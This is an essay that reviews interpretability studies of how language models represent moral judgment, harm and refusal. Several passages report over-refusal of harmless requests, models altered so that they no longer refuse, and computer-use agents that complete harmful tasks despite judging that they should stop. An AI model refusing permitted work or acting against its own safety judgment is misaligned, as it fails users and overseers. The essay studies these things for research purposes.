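Sentimentalists hold that moral judgments come from feelings of approval and disapproval. They would expect a counterpart of a moral seeming to have valence, so they might object that it is unfair to require a moral direction to have no trace of pleasantness. People who feel horror at cruelty can still see it as wrong.

The objection succeeds against anyone who would disqualify a direction merely for overlapping with valence, but sentimentalists still need to distinguish moral feelings from other feelings. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume points out that good music and good wine both give pleasure, yet nobody calls the wine harmonious. He thought moral approval was a particular kind of pleasure, which people feel when they consider someone's character without regard to their own interests. A direction that gave the rotting rat and the thief similar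 scores would not make Hume's distinction.

Mixed feelings in people also don't explain the models' mistakes about grammar. The people in Cho and colleagues' study presumably disliked reading a sentence about abandoned children, but they still rated its grammar highly. They may have set aside a first impression that the sentence was bad in every way, much as the models did when they reasoned step by step. Ratings given under time pressure could show whether people have such an impression.

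A sentimentalist could also look for a better candidate than general valence. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted separate directions for guilt, anger, sadness and fear, among others. If guilt and anger affected a model's verdicts about wrongdoing while sadness and fear did not, the model would have something closer to moral disapproval than to dislike. This still would not satisfy Huemer, because guilt and anger are feelings and he takes moral intuitions to be intellectual appearances.

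## Do models separate moral wrongs from breaches of convention?

People disapprove of many things that are not morally wrong. They would disapprove of a mourner who wore a swimsuit to a funeral, and also of one who stole from the widow. The family could make the swimsuit acceptable by asking everyone to wear one, but most people think no request or custom could make the theft acceptable. A direction that tracked only how strongly people disapprove would not capture this difference.

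### Would it be wrong if the rules allowed it?

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel turned the difference into a test. His teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, held that children under about six understand wrong behaviour as little more than behaviour that gets punished. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel doubted this. He and his colleagues described a misdeed to children, such as pushing someone off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school, and asked questions like these:

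- Is it wrong?
- Would it be wrong if the school had no rule against it, or if the head teacher allowed it?
- Would it be wrong at another school, in another country or at another time?
- Why is it wrong?

Most children distinguished pushing from wearing pyjamas by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. They said pushing was wrong everywhere, whatever the teacher said, because it hurt someone. They said wearing pyjamas was wrong only where a rule forbade it, and cited custom, order or the threat of punishment. Adults punish both, so the children can't have been using punishment alone to tell them apart.

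The test separates moral judgments from other kinds of judgment, but a false moral judgment can still pass it. Someone who thinks that writing with the left hand is wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities permit, passes the test even though that belief is false.

Psychologists disagree about how far Turiel's findings extend beyond playground cases. Turiel thought that moral judgments concern harm, justice or rights. Richard Shweder and colleagues asked orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, about a widow who eats fish, and about a son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The Hindus treated both as serious moral wrongs, while Americans in Chicago saw nothing wrong with either. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the two groups disagreed about the facts. The Hindus believed that the son's meal would harm his father by denying his soul salvation.

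Jonathan Haidt used taboo acts meant to be harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it, and asked whether anyone was hurt. People in Recife, Brazil, moralised these acts more than people in Philadelphia did, though social class made a larger difference than city. But Haidt didn't ask about authority, and he counted a wish to punish as a sign of moral judgment, a criterion Turiel rejects. Two later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues used questions closer to Turiel's. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they called harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag.

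The parts of Turiel's pattern can also occur separately. Orthodox Jewish children judged that no authority could lift certain religious rules, but also that the rules did not bind everyone. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked about more serious wrongs than playground ones in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, and many answers departed from the pattern. People tend to judge an act less wrong if it happened far away or long ago, or if an authority consented to it. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports the same tendency in Seoul and Los Angeles. Critics have challenged the seven-society study, and Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) defended it in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*. Sackris goes further in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* and doubts that moral judgment is a distinctive kind of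 judgment.

So defining morality by Turiel's questions would be rash. They are still useful for testing whether a direction tracks approval, because a language model is in roughly the position Kohlberg thought small children were in. It learns from text in which people condemn both theft and bad manners. If its moral direction tracked only the strength of that condemnation, a breach of convention would score the same as a moral wrong that people condemn equally strongly.

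A difference in readings would rule out only this simple version of the hypothesis. People call thieves wicked and bad guests rude, so a model could learn two styles of disapproval without representing wrongness. Emotion could also produce a difference. Shaun Nichols found that people treat disgusting behaviour, such as spitting into one's glass at dinner, much like a moral wrong even if the host permits it. He concluded that strong feeling sets such rules apart from conventions. But when Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71% of participants said the spitting affected the other guests badly, so harm may explain the result.

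### Fourteen models and a social-norm control

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* bases its control condition on Turiel's distinction. Yu and colleagues studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used GPT-5-mini to expand a published set of one-sentence scenes to over 200 for each of five moral foundations (all but liberty) and as many for breaches of social norms. In one care scene, a girl smirks when a stranger drops a phone on the train. At each layer, they took the difference between the mean activations for each foundation's scenes and for the social-norm scenes.

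Both the moral and the social-norm scenes describe breaches, so comparing them should cancel out whatever all breaches have in common. This makes the comparison better suited to the question than one between moral and neutral sentences. But it cancels out strength of disapproval only if people disapprove of both sets equally. Thirty-nine people, mostly PhD students, rated the wrongness of the moral scenes, averaging 3.45 out of 5 for the original scenes and 3.31 for the new ones. Yu and colleagues give no ratings for the social-norm scenes. If people find those less bad, as seems likely, the directions partly measure how bad a breach is.

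Yu and colleagues compared the scenes' wording, using software that scores how positive or negative a text's words are. The moral scenes were not consistently more negative than the social-norm ones. This is only weak reassurance, because the software was evidently not measuring how bad the acts were. It gave the scenes about disloyalty the most positive score.

They then tested the directions on comments from the website Reddit. The comments came from a collection that Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, had trained annotators label for moral concerns. For each foundation, Yu and colleagues compared the readings for comments with that label to readings for a baseline group, using a standardised distance:

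*W̃* = *W*₁ / *σ*

*W*₁ is the average distance the readings in one group would have to move to match those in the other, and *σ* is the typical spread within the groups. If the two groups' distributions have the same shape, *W̃* is the gap between their averages in standard deviations.

The moral comments separated from the baseline in all 35 base-model cases (seven models, five foundations each), with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. The AUC, the chance that a random moral comment gets a higher reading than a random baseline comment, was above 0.55 in every case (0.5 would mean no separation). Authority had the largest median distance, 0.39, and loyalty the smallest, 0.24.

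These distances are modest, although Yu and colleagues conclude that the foundations are "highly separable linear axes". If the readings follow bell curves and the groups are equally large, the best cut-off would sort 64% of comments correctly at a distance of 0.71 and 53% at 0.16.

The perfect score of 35 out of 35 is also partly due to how the layers were chosen. The reported layer was the one with the largest distance among those where the moral comments had the higher readings. A foundation could therefore count as a success even if its moral comments had the lower readings at many layers. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the moral comments had the lower readings at 33% of layers, averaged over the foundations.

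A more serious problem is that the baseline comments probably weren't about breaches of convention. Yu and colleagues call them "Social Norm" posts, but the annotators had no such category. Their labels covered six moral concerns, moral judgments that fit none of the six, and whether the moral sentiment was explicit. The baseline therefore seems to consist of comments without moral content, which is how Yu and colleagues describe it in one place. If so, the 35 cases show that the directions separate moral comments from other comments, but not that they separate moral wrongs such as theft from breaches of convention such as bad manners. The labels also cover both praise and blame. A comment admiring kindness and one condemning cruelty both count as care, so a direction that tracked only the topic could do well on this test.

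Even a clean separation from social norms would not have matched Turiel's distinction between morality and convention. Moral Foundations Theory counts disrespect for authority as a moral matter, but Turiel's standard examples of breaches of convention include calling a teacher by her first name. If authority is the best-separated foundation, the directions probably do not pick out acts that would be wrong whatever an authority said.

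Some foundations are also more distinct from one another than others. Loyalty and authority nearly coincide in all 14 models, at distances of 0.06 to 0.27. In 12 of the models, fairness is closer to authority than to care. Yu and colleagues argue that models separate morality into several "irreducible" dimensions, which is plausible for care and sanctity but hardly for loyalty and authority.

They also broke down the activations of four models into narrower features with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks trained to rebuild the activations from a few components at a time. Some features under care respond to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. But one feature under authority responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one under fairness responds to the strength of evidence in studies, so these two seem to track topics more than moral judgments.

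### Tuning and steering

The effect of instruction tuning on the separation varied by model family. It raised the distance for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but lowered all five distances in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of layers where the direction was reversed fell from 33% to 4%.

Yu and colleagues measured the changes in distance at the layer where the base model separated the comments best. This biases the comparison towards finding a loss, because a tuned model that separated them equally well at another layer would appear to have got worse. The choice of layer probably does not explain all the losses in the Qwen2.5 models, because their highest distances at any layer were also typically lower or about the same after tuning. The base models' results support the conclusion that later training modifies this information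 about moral topics but does not create it.

Yu and colleagues steered the models towards or away from one foundation while the models answered a questionnaire about the foundations on a five-point scale. They tried seven steering strengths, up to 20% of the activations' typical size. In 68 of 70 pairs of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose almost linearly with steering strength.

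This result, too, comes from the best layer. Yu and colleagues searched every layer for one where the line sloped upwards and fitted well, so a pair counted as a success if a single layer passed. A small enough push on any smooth system has a roughly proportional effect, so some random directions might well pass too. The size of the effect is more informative. The reported slopes imply that the strongest push raised scores by about 0.5 points in the tuned Mistral-7B but only 0.03 in its base version, and by about 0.3 points in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B and 0.1 in its base version. In the Qwen models, tuning weakened the effect by a factor of two to four.

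The directions can therefore change how strongly some models endorse moral statements. But the questionnaire covers the moral foundations, not conventions, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering would change answers about theft more than answers about table manners. Researchers could test this by asking a steered model Turiel's questions. Steering along a direction for wrongness should make the model more likely to say that an act would be wrong even if the rules allowed it.

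### English and Chinese probes

Conventions vary between communities more obviously than rules against cruelty do, so comparing languages might help to tell the two apart. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, trained moral probes on Llama-3.1 in English and in Chinese. They took moral keywords from a dictionary for each language and had Gemini 3 Pro write pairs of sentences around them. In one pair, the narrator visits an animal shelter and either volunteers out of compassion or ignores the animals out of apathy. For each language they trained ten probes, one for virtue and one for vice in each of the five foundations. Then they tested each probe on the other language and computed

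*δ* = accuracy from English to Chinese − accuracy from Chinese to English

Chinese probes worked better on English than English probes did on Chinese for care (*δ* about −0.28) and disloyalty (−0.29). The reverse was true for the virtues of sanctity (0.30) and authority (0.22). Probes for violations of sanctity transferred well in both directions, while those for unfairness, loyalty and defying authority transferred poorly in both.

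Hu and colleagues offer cultural explanations for the unequal transfer. They suggest that the Chinese concept of care is broader than the English one because it includes the Confucian ideal of *ren*, or benevolence, and that English ideas of authority apply more widely because they are more abstract. These explanations came after the results, and one relies on breadth while the other relies on abstractness. Unequal transfer can also arise without any difference in concepts. Suppose both languages use exactly the same direction for care. English sentences about care score 5 on it and other English sentences score −5, so the English probe's cut-off is 0. Chinese sentences about care score 4 and other Chinese sentences score 2, so the Chinese probe's cut-off is 3. The Chinese probe then sorts every English sentence correctly, while the English probe labels every Chinese sentence as care.

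The data also differ in size, with 11,014 Chinese sentences and 4,208 English ones, and the two dictionaries divide morality differently. The Chinese one lists refusing bribes under loyalty, where an English speaker would expect fairness. Translating the same sentences into both languages would remove these differences, and testing a second family of models would show whether the pattern is specific to Llama. Until someone does this, the results are poor evidence about Chinese or English morality.

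They are no better as evidence about convention, because the data mix it with morality. The Chinese virtues include greeting an elderly neighbour and speaking elegantly at a solemn meeting, and the vices include joining in loud chatter in a sacred place. Hu and colleagues also extracted directions by subtracting vice from virtue, and a direction built from such examples would treat good manners as a virtue by design. When they steered with the sanctity direction, a narrator who saw an altar bowed before it instead of recalling a story.

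### Harmless taboos

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* describes the written responses of GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 to harmless taboo acts like Haidt's. The models condemned these acts much as people do, though slightly less. How bothersome they rated an act predicted how wrong they judged it, but how harmful they rated it did not. This fits the approval hypothesis well, since a model could learn from human writing that people condemn such acts even when nobody is hurt. But it doesn't count against the models having something like moral intuitions, because human judgments of these acts follow the same pattern.

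In a second experiment, GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but often helped users who asked for assistance with them. It always refused in a comparison case where the malicious intent was explicit. Perhaps the model treats the taboos as matters of taste, or perhaps its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests but not distasteful ones. Asking the model whether the acts would still be wrong if everyone permitted them would help decide between these explanations.

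### Sharper tests

Researchers can put Turiel's permission question to a direction as well as to a person. They would write two versions of each scene, one in which everyone forbids the act and one in which everyone, including the law, approves of it. If *r* is the reading on a direction where higher means more acceptable, then for each act the effect of approval is

*E* = *r*(approved) − *r*(forbidden)

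Suppose approval raises the reading for wearing pyjamas to school from −1 to 1, and the reading for tormenting a prisoner from −3 to −2.8. The reading rises by 2 for the pyjamas and by 0.2 for the torment, so the direction distinguishes a rule that approval can suspend from one that it can't. The two acts don't need to start out equally bad, because each change is measured from that act's own starting reading.

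People should rate the same scenes, because Fessler and colleagues' results suggest that approval will also soften their judgments of cruelty a little. Approval will probably affect their judgments of conventions more. *Moral conformity in a digital world*, a Polish experiment using the published scenes that Yu and colleagues started from, cites earlier findings that people conform more on social norms than on moral ones.

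A direction could still pass this test by tracking the approval of the people who wrote the training text. When novelists and historians describe societies that applaud cruelty, they often make their own horror clear, and a model could learn to track the writer's attitude. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts, assuming that cruelty and slavery are wrong.

| Case | Direction tracks approval in the story | Direction tracks approval in the training text | Direction tracks wrongness |
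|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a story approves of tormenting prisoners | Acceptable | Bad | Bad |
| Everyone in a story denounces a harmless hobby | Bad | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| A model whose training text mostly defends slavery processes a neutral description of it | No prediction | Acceptable | Bad |

Acts that only one community condemns can help separate the first two hypotheses. A researcher could write two versions of the story of the widow who eats fish, one set in Bhubaneswar and one in Chicago, and see whether the reading differs. Turiel's reply to Shweder applies here, because a model may associate the Indian setting with beliefs about harm to the husband's spirit. The story would therefore have to make clear that nobody in it thinks the meal does harm.

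Only the slavery case can distinguish a direction that tracks wrongness from one that tracks approval in the training text, and it cannot be tested on a current model. Current models have learned from much modern writing that condemns slavery, so both hypotheses predict that the direction will classify slavery as bad. The test needs a model trained only on text from before a certain date, in a society where most writers defended slavery. Researchers could extract a direction from acts that people judged then as they do now, such as murder and rescue, and then measure where a description of a slave sale falls along it. They would also have to measure how often the training text condemns slavery, because abolitionists and formerly enslaved people were publishing too.

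If the direction marked the sale as bad, it would differ from the prevailing opinion in the model's sources, but it would not necessarily be tracking wrongness. It might be responding only to the suffering in the description, as a direction for pleasantness would. Researchers should therefore also test the same model on descriptions of happy, harmless conduct that its sources condemned, such as a wedding between a black woman and a white man. A direction that tracked approval in the training text would mark the wedding as bad, but one that tracked wrongness or pleasantness would not. To distinguish wrongness from pleasantness, researchers could add a cruelty that the sources approved of and described cheerfully, such as a slaveholder's account of a profitable sale.

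## Does a model register harm separately from its decision to refuse?

A seeming can persist when belief or action goes the other way. A nurse, for example, may carry out an order that seems wrong to her. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but the training is imperfect, so chatbots answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Researchers can use these errors to look for something similar to the nurse's case. If a model's activations still represented the answered request as harmful and the refused one as harmless, the activations would have one feature of a seeming. If they represented only whether the model was about to refuse, the supposed "harmfulness direction" would actually be a refusal direction.

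Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal depends largely on one direction. But according to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that several independent directions are involved. Researchers often assumed that the refusal direction also measured how harmful a request was.

### Two positions in the prompt

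In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. A chat model receives the user's request followed by a few fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends. Zhao and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the end of the request and at the last marker, just before the model begins its answer.

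They used two groups of requests as reference points, harmful ones that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They could then score any other request, with activations *h*, by which group it was closer to:

*s* = cos(*h*, *m*ᵣ) − cos(*h*, *m*ₐ)

Here *m*ᵣ is the average for the refused harmful requests and *m*ₐ is the average for the answered harmless ones. The two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the informative cases are the model's mistakes.

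| The model's mistake | End of the request | Last marker |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a harmful request | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Refuses a harmless request | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations group by harmfulness at the end of the request, but at the last marker they group by what the model goes on to do. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other markers and the positions just before them. The end of the request was the only position where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in all the models.

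They raise an objection to their own interpretation. The activations at the last marker might also represent harmfulness, but incorrectly, and the model might make these mistakes because it misjudges the requests. Grouping alone can't rule this out, so they turn to steering.

### Asking the model about harm

Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker after it. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction while the model processed a harmless request could make it refuse, so one could not tell from refusals alone what each direction represents.

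They therefore added a question after the request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

| Request | Without steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
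| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

They conclude that only the harmfulness direction changes whether the model classifies a request as harmful. The cake example is weak evidence that the refusal direction has no such effect, because the answer was already "No". In the bomb example, the refusal direction does change the answer, but towards "harmless". If it represented harm, it should have made the model more likely to answer that a bomb could cause harm. Both examples can be explained if the refusal direction makes words of refusal more likely, whatever the question.

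The harmfulness direction is harder to explain as a push towards particular words, because it makes the model say "Certainly" when asked whether a request is harmful but refuse when given the request alone.

A reader of the online summary by Zhao and colleagues objected that answering "No" is not refusing, because refusing means declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction seems to work shallowly, by eliciting words the model has learned to use when it refuses. They added that a steered model might either decline or answer something like "No" if the prompt did not ask for one of the two words.

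The steering result has replicated only in part. When Reblitz-Richardson added a harmfulness direction to Qwen2.5-14B in 2026, 33% of the model's answers about harm flipped. In Llama-3.1-8B, 23% flipped at first, but none did in a more careful test that matched the steering strength and included a random direction for comparison. In that test, the answers moved slightly towards "harmless". The evidence that this direction controls a model's answers about harm is therefore good for some models and poor for others.

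### Harmless but refused

Models tend to refuse harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Zhao and colleagues found that these requests look harmless in the model's activations at the end of the request, which suggests that those activations register more than alarming words. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also reports that the model's representations of wrongly refused requests overlap with those of requests it answers.

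Zhao and colleagues say that the model "believes" such a request to be harmless, but they mean only that its activations are closer to those for harmless requests. The model is a little like a cashier who can see that a seventy-year-old customer is old enough but asks for proof of age because the shop requires it.

This is a weaker kind of independence than the Müller-Lyer illusion shows, because refusing is an action rather than a belief. To match the illusion, a model's harm reading would have to stay high after the model had concluded that the request was harmless. In the steering test, the reading and the stated conclusion changed together. That suggests a state that inclines the model towards a verdict but does not persist when the model reaches the opposite one.

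A gap between judgment and action can also occur without anything like a seeming, when an agent's verdict has too little influence on what it does. *SEAM* (2026) describes tests of AI agents that operate a computer through its screens. When asked for a judgment, agents that reasoned first said to stop on 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and on 9% to 15% of similar harmless ones. But they often completed the harmful tasks anyway, and asking for the judgment just before the final step reduced how often they did so by only 11.5 percentage points.

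Zhao and colleagues also turned the harm reading into a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the group its activations resemble. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. Latent Guard did about as well overall and was particularly good at recognising harmless requests that models had refused. On one type of disguised harmful request, it was right 75% of the time using Qwen2's activations, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

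*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports a different ranking. When each detector was set to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2% of plainly worded harmful requests and Latent Guard caught 57.6%. Most of the models in the study had about a billion parameters or fewer, which may have put Latent Guard at a disadvantage.

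### Are harm and refusal really two things?

The low cosine between the two directions is weaker evidence than it looks. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, changing only the position at which it recorded activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and separated most in the late layers. *HARC* found the separation in five model families, so it is common, but it does not hold throughout a model.

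Llorente-Saguer compared directions derived from two ways of recording activations. One method took the highest value of each activation across the whole request, and the other used only the last marker. The directions were about 73 degrees apart on average, yet each separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, and still separated them well when applied to the other method's recordings. Because the same contrast can produce directions this far apart, the case for separate representations of harm and refusal has to rest on the model's mistakes and on steering.

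The origins of the two directions also give some support to the idea that models register harm separately from deciding to refuse. Llorente-Saguer found a harm direction in base models, which nobody has trained to refuse, and in models that others had altered so that they no longer refuse. The altered models separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as the originals did, with scores within 0.003 of each other on a scale where 1 is perfect. The refusal direction seems to come mostly from later training. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo-3 had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model.

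All of these directions may partly reflect how requests are worded, a problem Wang and colleagues showed for harmfulness probes. In Llorente-Saguer's data, a classifier that checked only the requests' final punctuation scored above 0.99, because the harmful requests in one collection ended with full stops and those in the harmless collection rarely did. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before extracting any directions.

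Maruyama, Pace and colleagues, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, found that harm directions scored very highly even at the start of training, before the model had learned anything. When the harmless test requests had the same form as the harmful ones, the score started near chance and rose during training. So a model learns something about harm beyond the form of a request, but an ordinary test greatly overstates how much.

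Their steering results also suggest that harm is only one influence on refusal. Adding a harm direction to the final model could make it refuse almost everything, but subtracting the direction lowered its refusal rate only modestly.

### From harmful to wrong

Even a perfect measure of harm would not measure wrongness. A surgeon who removes a diseased leg with the patient's consent injures the patient without wronging him, though one could argue that successful surgery does no harm overall because it leaves him better off. A boxer who fairly breaks an opponent's nose does leave him worse off, and most people think the opponent has no moral complaint.

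A person can also wrong someone without harming them. Suppose a man promises his dying friend that he will scatter her ashes at sea, then puts them in a bin because the drive is too long. If Ross is right about promises, breaking this one counts against what he did, even if nobody is worse off.

Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could *cause harm*. A model could answer correctly by predicting injuries and losses, without representing consent, promises or rights. Asking whether it would be wrong to do what the request describes would come closer to testing for a moral seeming.

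The angles between directions don't settle how distinct harm and morality are inside models. The harm direction in GPT-OSS-20B overlapped little with the moral-against-neutral directions, but Reblitz-Richardson took the harm direction from the ends of requests and the moral directions from averages over whole sentences. Judging by the 73-degree angle Llorente-Saguer reported, such a difference in method could explain much of the low overlap.

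A better test by Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of similar requests with opposite outcomes, and exchanged part of the activations between them. The share of the full effect that came from the moral directions was

*R* = effect of exchanging only the moral directions / effect of exchanging all the activations

In OLMo-3, *R* was 0.66 for the model's moral verdict but only 0.24 for refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that this model's refusals depend on harm rather than on moral content in general. That is plausible, but exchanging the harm direction alone reproduced only 0.33 of the effect on refusal, so most of what drives refusal is unexplained. With 42 pairs, the difference between verdict and refusal was also too uncertain to rule out zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, *R* was 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for the verdict, and exchanging the harm direction alone gave 0.59 for refusal. Refusal may therefore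 be closely tied to moral judgment in Llama-3.1-8B but only loosely in OLMo-3.

### Whose idea of harm?

Developers and safety researchers also define the category "harmful request" for their own purposes. The list of harms for a safety classifier in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) includes both unethical behaviour and profanity. In *CourtGuard* (2026), a text is unsafe if it violates whatever policy the user supplies, and one policy prohibits advice without a clear disclaimer.

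Developers' policies do contain moral distinctions. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes Anthropic's guidance for Claude, under which the model should consider how severe a harm is, whether the person affected consented and how responsible Claude would be. But Claude should also take care with content that is "contentious and potentially embarrassing", and count damage to Anthropic among the possible harms. A direction extracted from requests that such a policy allows and forbids could therefore partly track what would embarrass the developer.

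Base models have harm directions too, so developers' later training is not the only source of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Policy still has an influence, because researchers choose which requests to call harmful. A direction from a base model could track what the requests they chose have in common, without the model having learned any developer's preferences.

Requests on which harm, wrongness and policy disagree would help to separate them:

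| Request for help with | Harms someone | Wrongs someone | Breaks a typical policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a neighbour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning an amputation the patient has agreed to | Yes | No | No |
| Wording a false excuse for a broken promise that will cost nobody anything | No | Yes | No |
| Writing an obscene poem to read alone | No | No | Yes, if it bans profanity |

A direction for harm should group the poisoning with the amputation, a direction for wrongness should group it with the false excuse, and a direction for policy should group it with the poem. The requests would need matched wording, since "amputation" sounds more alarming than "excuse". Zhao and colleagues' comparison of harmful requests with requests about cakes cannot separate the three directions, because a request about a bomb is harmful, wrong and against policy, while a request about a cake is none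 of these.

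## Does a moral direction incline a model towards a judgment, as a seeming would?

When an act seems wrong to someone, she is inclined to judge it wrong, even if she ends up judging otherwise. This inclination is the second feature in the five-part profile.

Steering gives some evidence that a moral direction inclines a model towards a judgment. The models La Cava and Tagarelli tested chose the most moral option more often when the researchers added a moral direction to their activations. But steering imposes a reading that the text did not produce, so it doesn't show whether the readings a model forms from the text affect its verdicts. A researcher can test that by changing the text and tracing the effect through the activations to the answer.

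### One event, told two ways

In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz took 100 dilemmas from two fictional series, *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each. In one dilemma, a servant called Hodor dies holding a door shut while his companions escape. In the sympathetic version he does not hesitate, and in the condemning version he does not understand what his companions want of him and could not have refused.

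They ran the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on these stories and compared the scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The model converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. If "Yes" scores *g* higher than "No", it is *e*ᵍ times as likely. The framing shift is the value of *g* for the sympathetic version minus its value for the condemning one.

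| Measurement | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average framing shift, in logits | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Dilemmas in which the sympathetic version favoured "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Best accuracy of a probe for sympathetic against condemning | 0.92 | 0.97 |

So the framing can be read from both models' activations, but it changes only the tuned model's answers. A few dilemmas with very large shifts raise the average, but the median shift of 6.83 still multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 900. Konrad and colleagues found a clear positive shift in all ten tuned models they tested, from three families, but they tested only one base model.

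The probes may not be detecting anything moral. They were at least 85% accurate at every layer, including the earliest, which suggests that they can identify the framing from tone and wording. *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier study of 40 *Attack on Titan* dilemmas, reports at most 80% accuracy after controlling for writing style. The versions also differ in whether Hodor could have refused, which matters morally, so a careful person might judge them differently too.

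One result suggests the tuned model responds to more than a sympathetic tone. In 17 dilemmas, the sympathetic version made "Yes" less likely, and in 15 of these the wrongdoer tells the story and defends what he did. Konrad and colleagues infer that the model is responding to the deed. A self-serving defence of an atrocity may well make a human reader more hostile too.

### How the framing reaches the verdict

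Konrad and colleagues used three further measurements to find out how the framing affects the tuned model's answer. The first is the *alignment cosine*. A model computes the logit for each word by multiplying its final activations by a list of numbers for that word. Subtracting the list for "No" from the list for "Yes" gives a judgment direction, *d*, and moving the final activations along it favours "Yes". The alignment cosine at a layer is

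*ρ* = cos(*f*, *d*)

where *f* is the difference between the mean activations for sympathetic and condemning versions at that layer.

In the base model, *ρ* never exceeded 0.05. In the tuned model it stayed below 0.05 until layer 22, then rose to 0.31 at layer 25 of 34. Konrad and colleagues emphasise that this is 8.4 times the base model's value at the same layer, but the ratio means little because the base value is close to what two unrelated directions would give. Even 0.31 corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees, so most of the framing direction still points elsewhere.

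The second measurement is *patching*, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Konrad and colleagues ran the tuned model on one version of a dilemma, replaced its activations at the last position with those from the other version, and computed

*R* = (patched gap − original gap) / (other version's gap − original gap)

An *R* of 1 would mean that the copied activations carried the whole difference in verdict. At layer 20, copying from the condemning version into the sympathetic one gave 0.89, and copying the other way gave 0.52. The model leaned heavily towards "No" even on the abstract versions, which may be why it was easier to push in that direction.

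At layer 20, then, the activations already held most of the information that would decide the answer, although the framing direction was still almost orthogonal to the judgment direction. Konrad and colleagues support this with an ablation. They found the four directions along which the two versions differed most, removed any component along the judgment direction, and ablated what remained. This reduced the framing shift by 82%, whereas ablating the judgment direction itself at that layer reduced it by only 20%. The information that later pushes the model towards "Yes" or "No" therefore first appears along directions other than the judgment direction.

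For the third measurement, Konrad and colleagues looked for the components that convert it. Attention heads are parts of a layer that bring information from earlier words to later ones. They chose the ten heads whose output differed most along the judgment direction between the two versions, and replaced each head's output with its average over all the stories. This reduced the framing shift from 12.18 to 5.04, while replacing ten random heads hardly changed it. All ten chosen heads are in the later layers, mostly layers 23 and 24, just before the alignment cosine peaks.

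These interventions are good evidence that something in how the tuned model processes the story inclines it towards a verdict, but weaker evidence that a single moral direction does. In *Shingeki no Features*, steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the gap between the verdicts, so this inclination seems to depend on several directions together.

### Was the base model unmoved, or just unable to answer?

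Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes how the model uses the representation, not whether it exists. On this view, the base model represents whether a story is sympathetic or condemning, but that representation does not incline it towards any verdict, so the model would have something like a moral representation without a seeming.

But the base model may have been bad at answering yes-or-no questions. A researcher can subtract the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes" even if the model gives both words almost no chance of coming next. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) guards against this by counting a base model's answer only if at least half of the model's probability falls on the answers offered. Konrad and colleagues report no such check.

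They mention a fault that could produce the same pattern. A standard way of loading Gemma-3 gives it a random output layer without warning, which makes every alignment cosine look like noise. They used a loader that avoids this, and the tuned model's strong results suggest that the loader worked. Still, it would be reassuring to see the base model answer an easy question about the same stories, such as whether Hodor held the door. If it preferred "Yes" just as strongly whatever the correct answer was, the fact that the framing didn't change its preference would not be evidence about morality.

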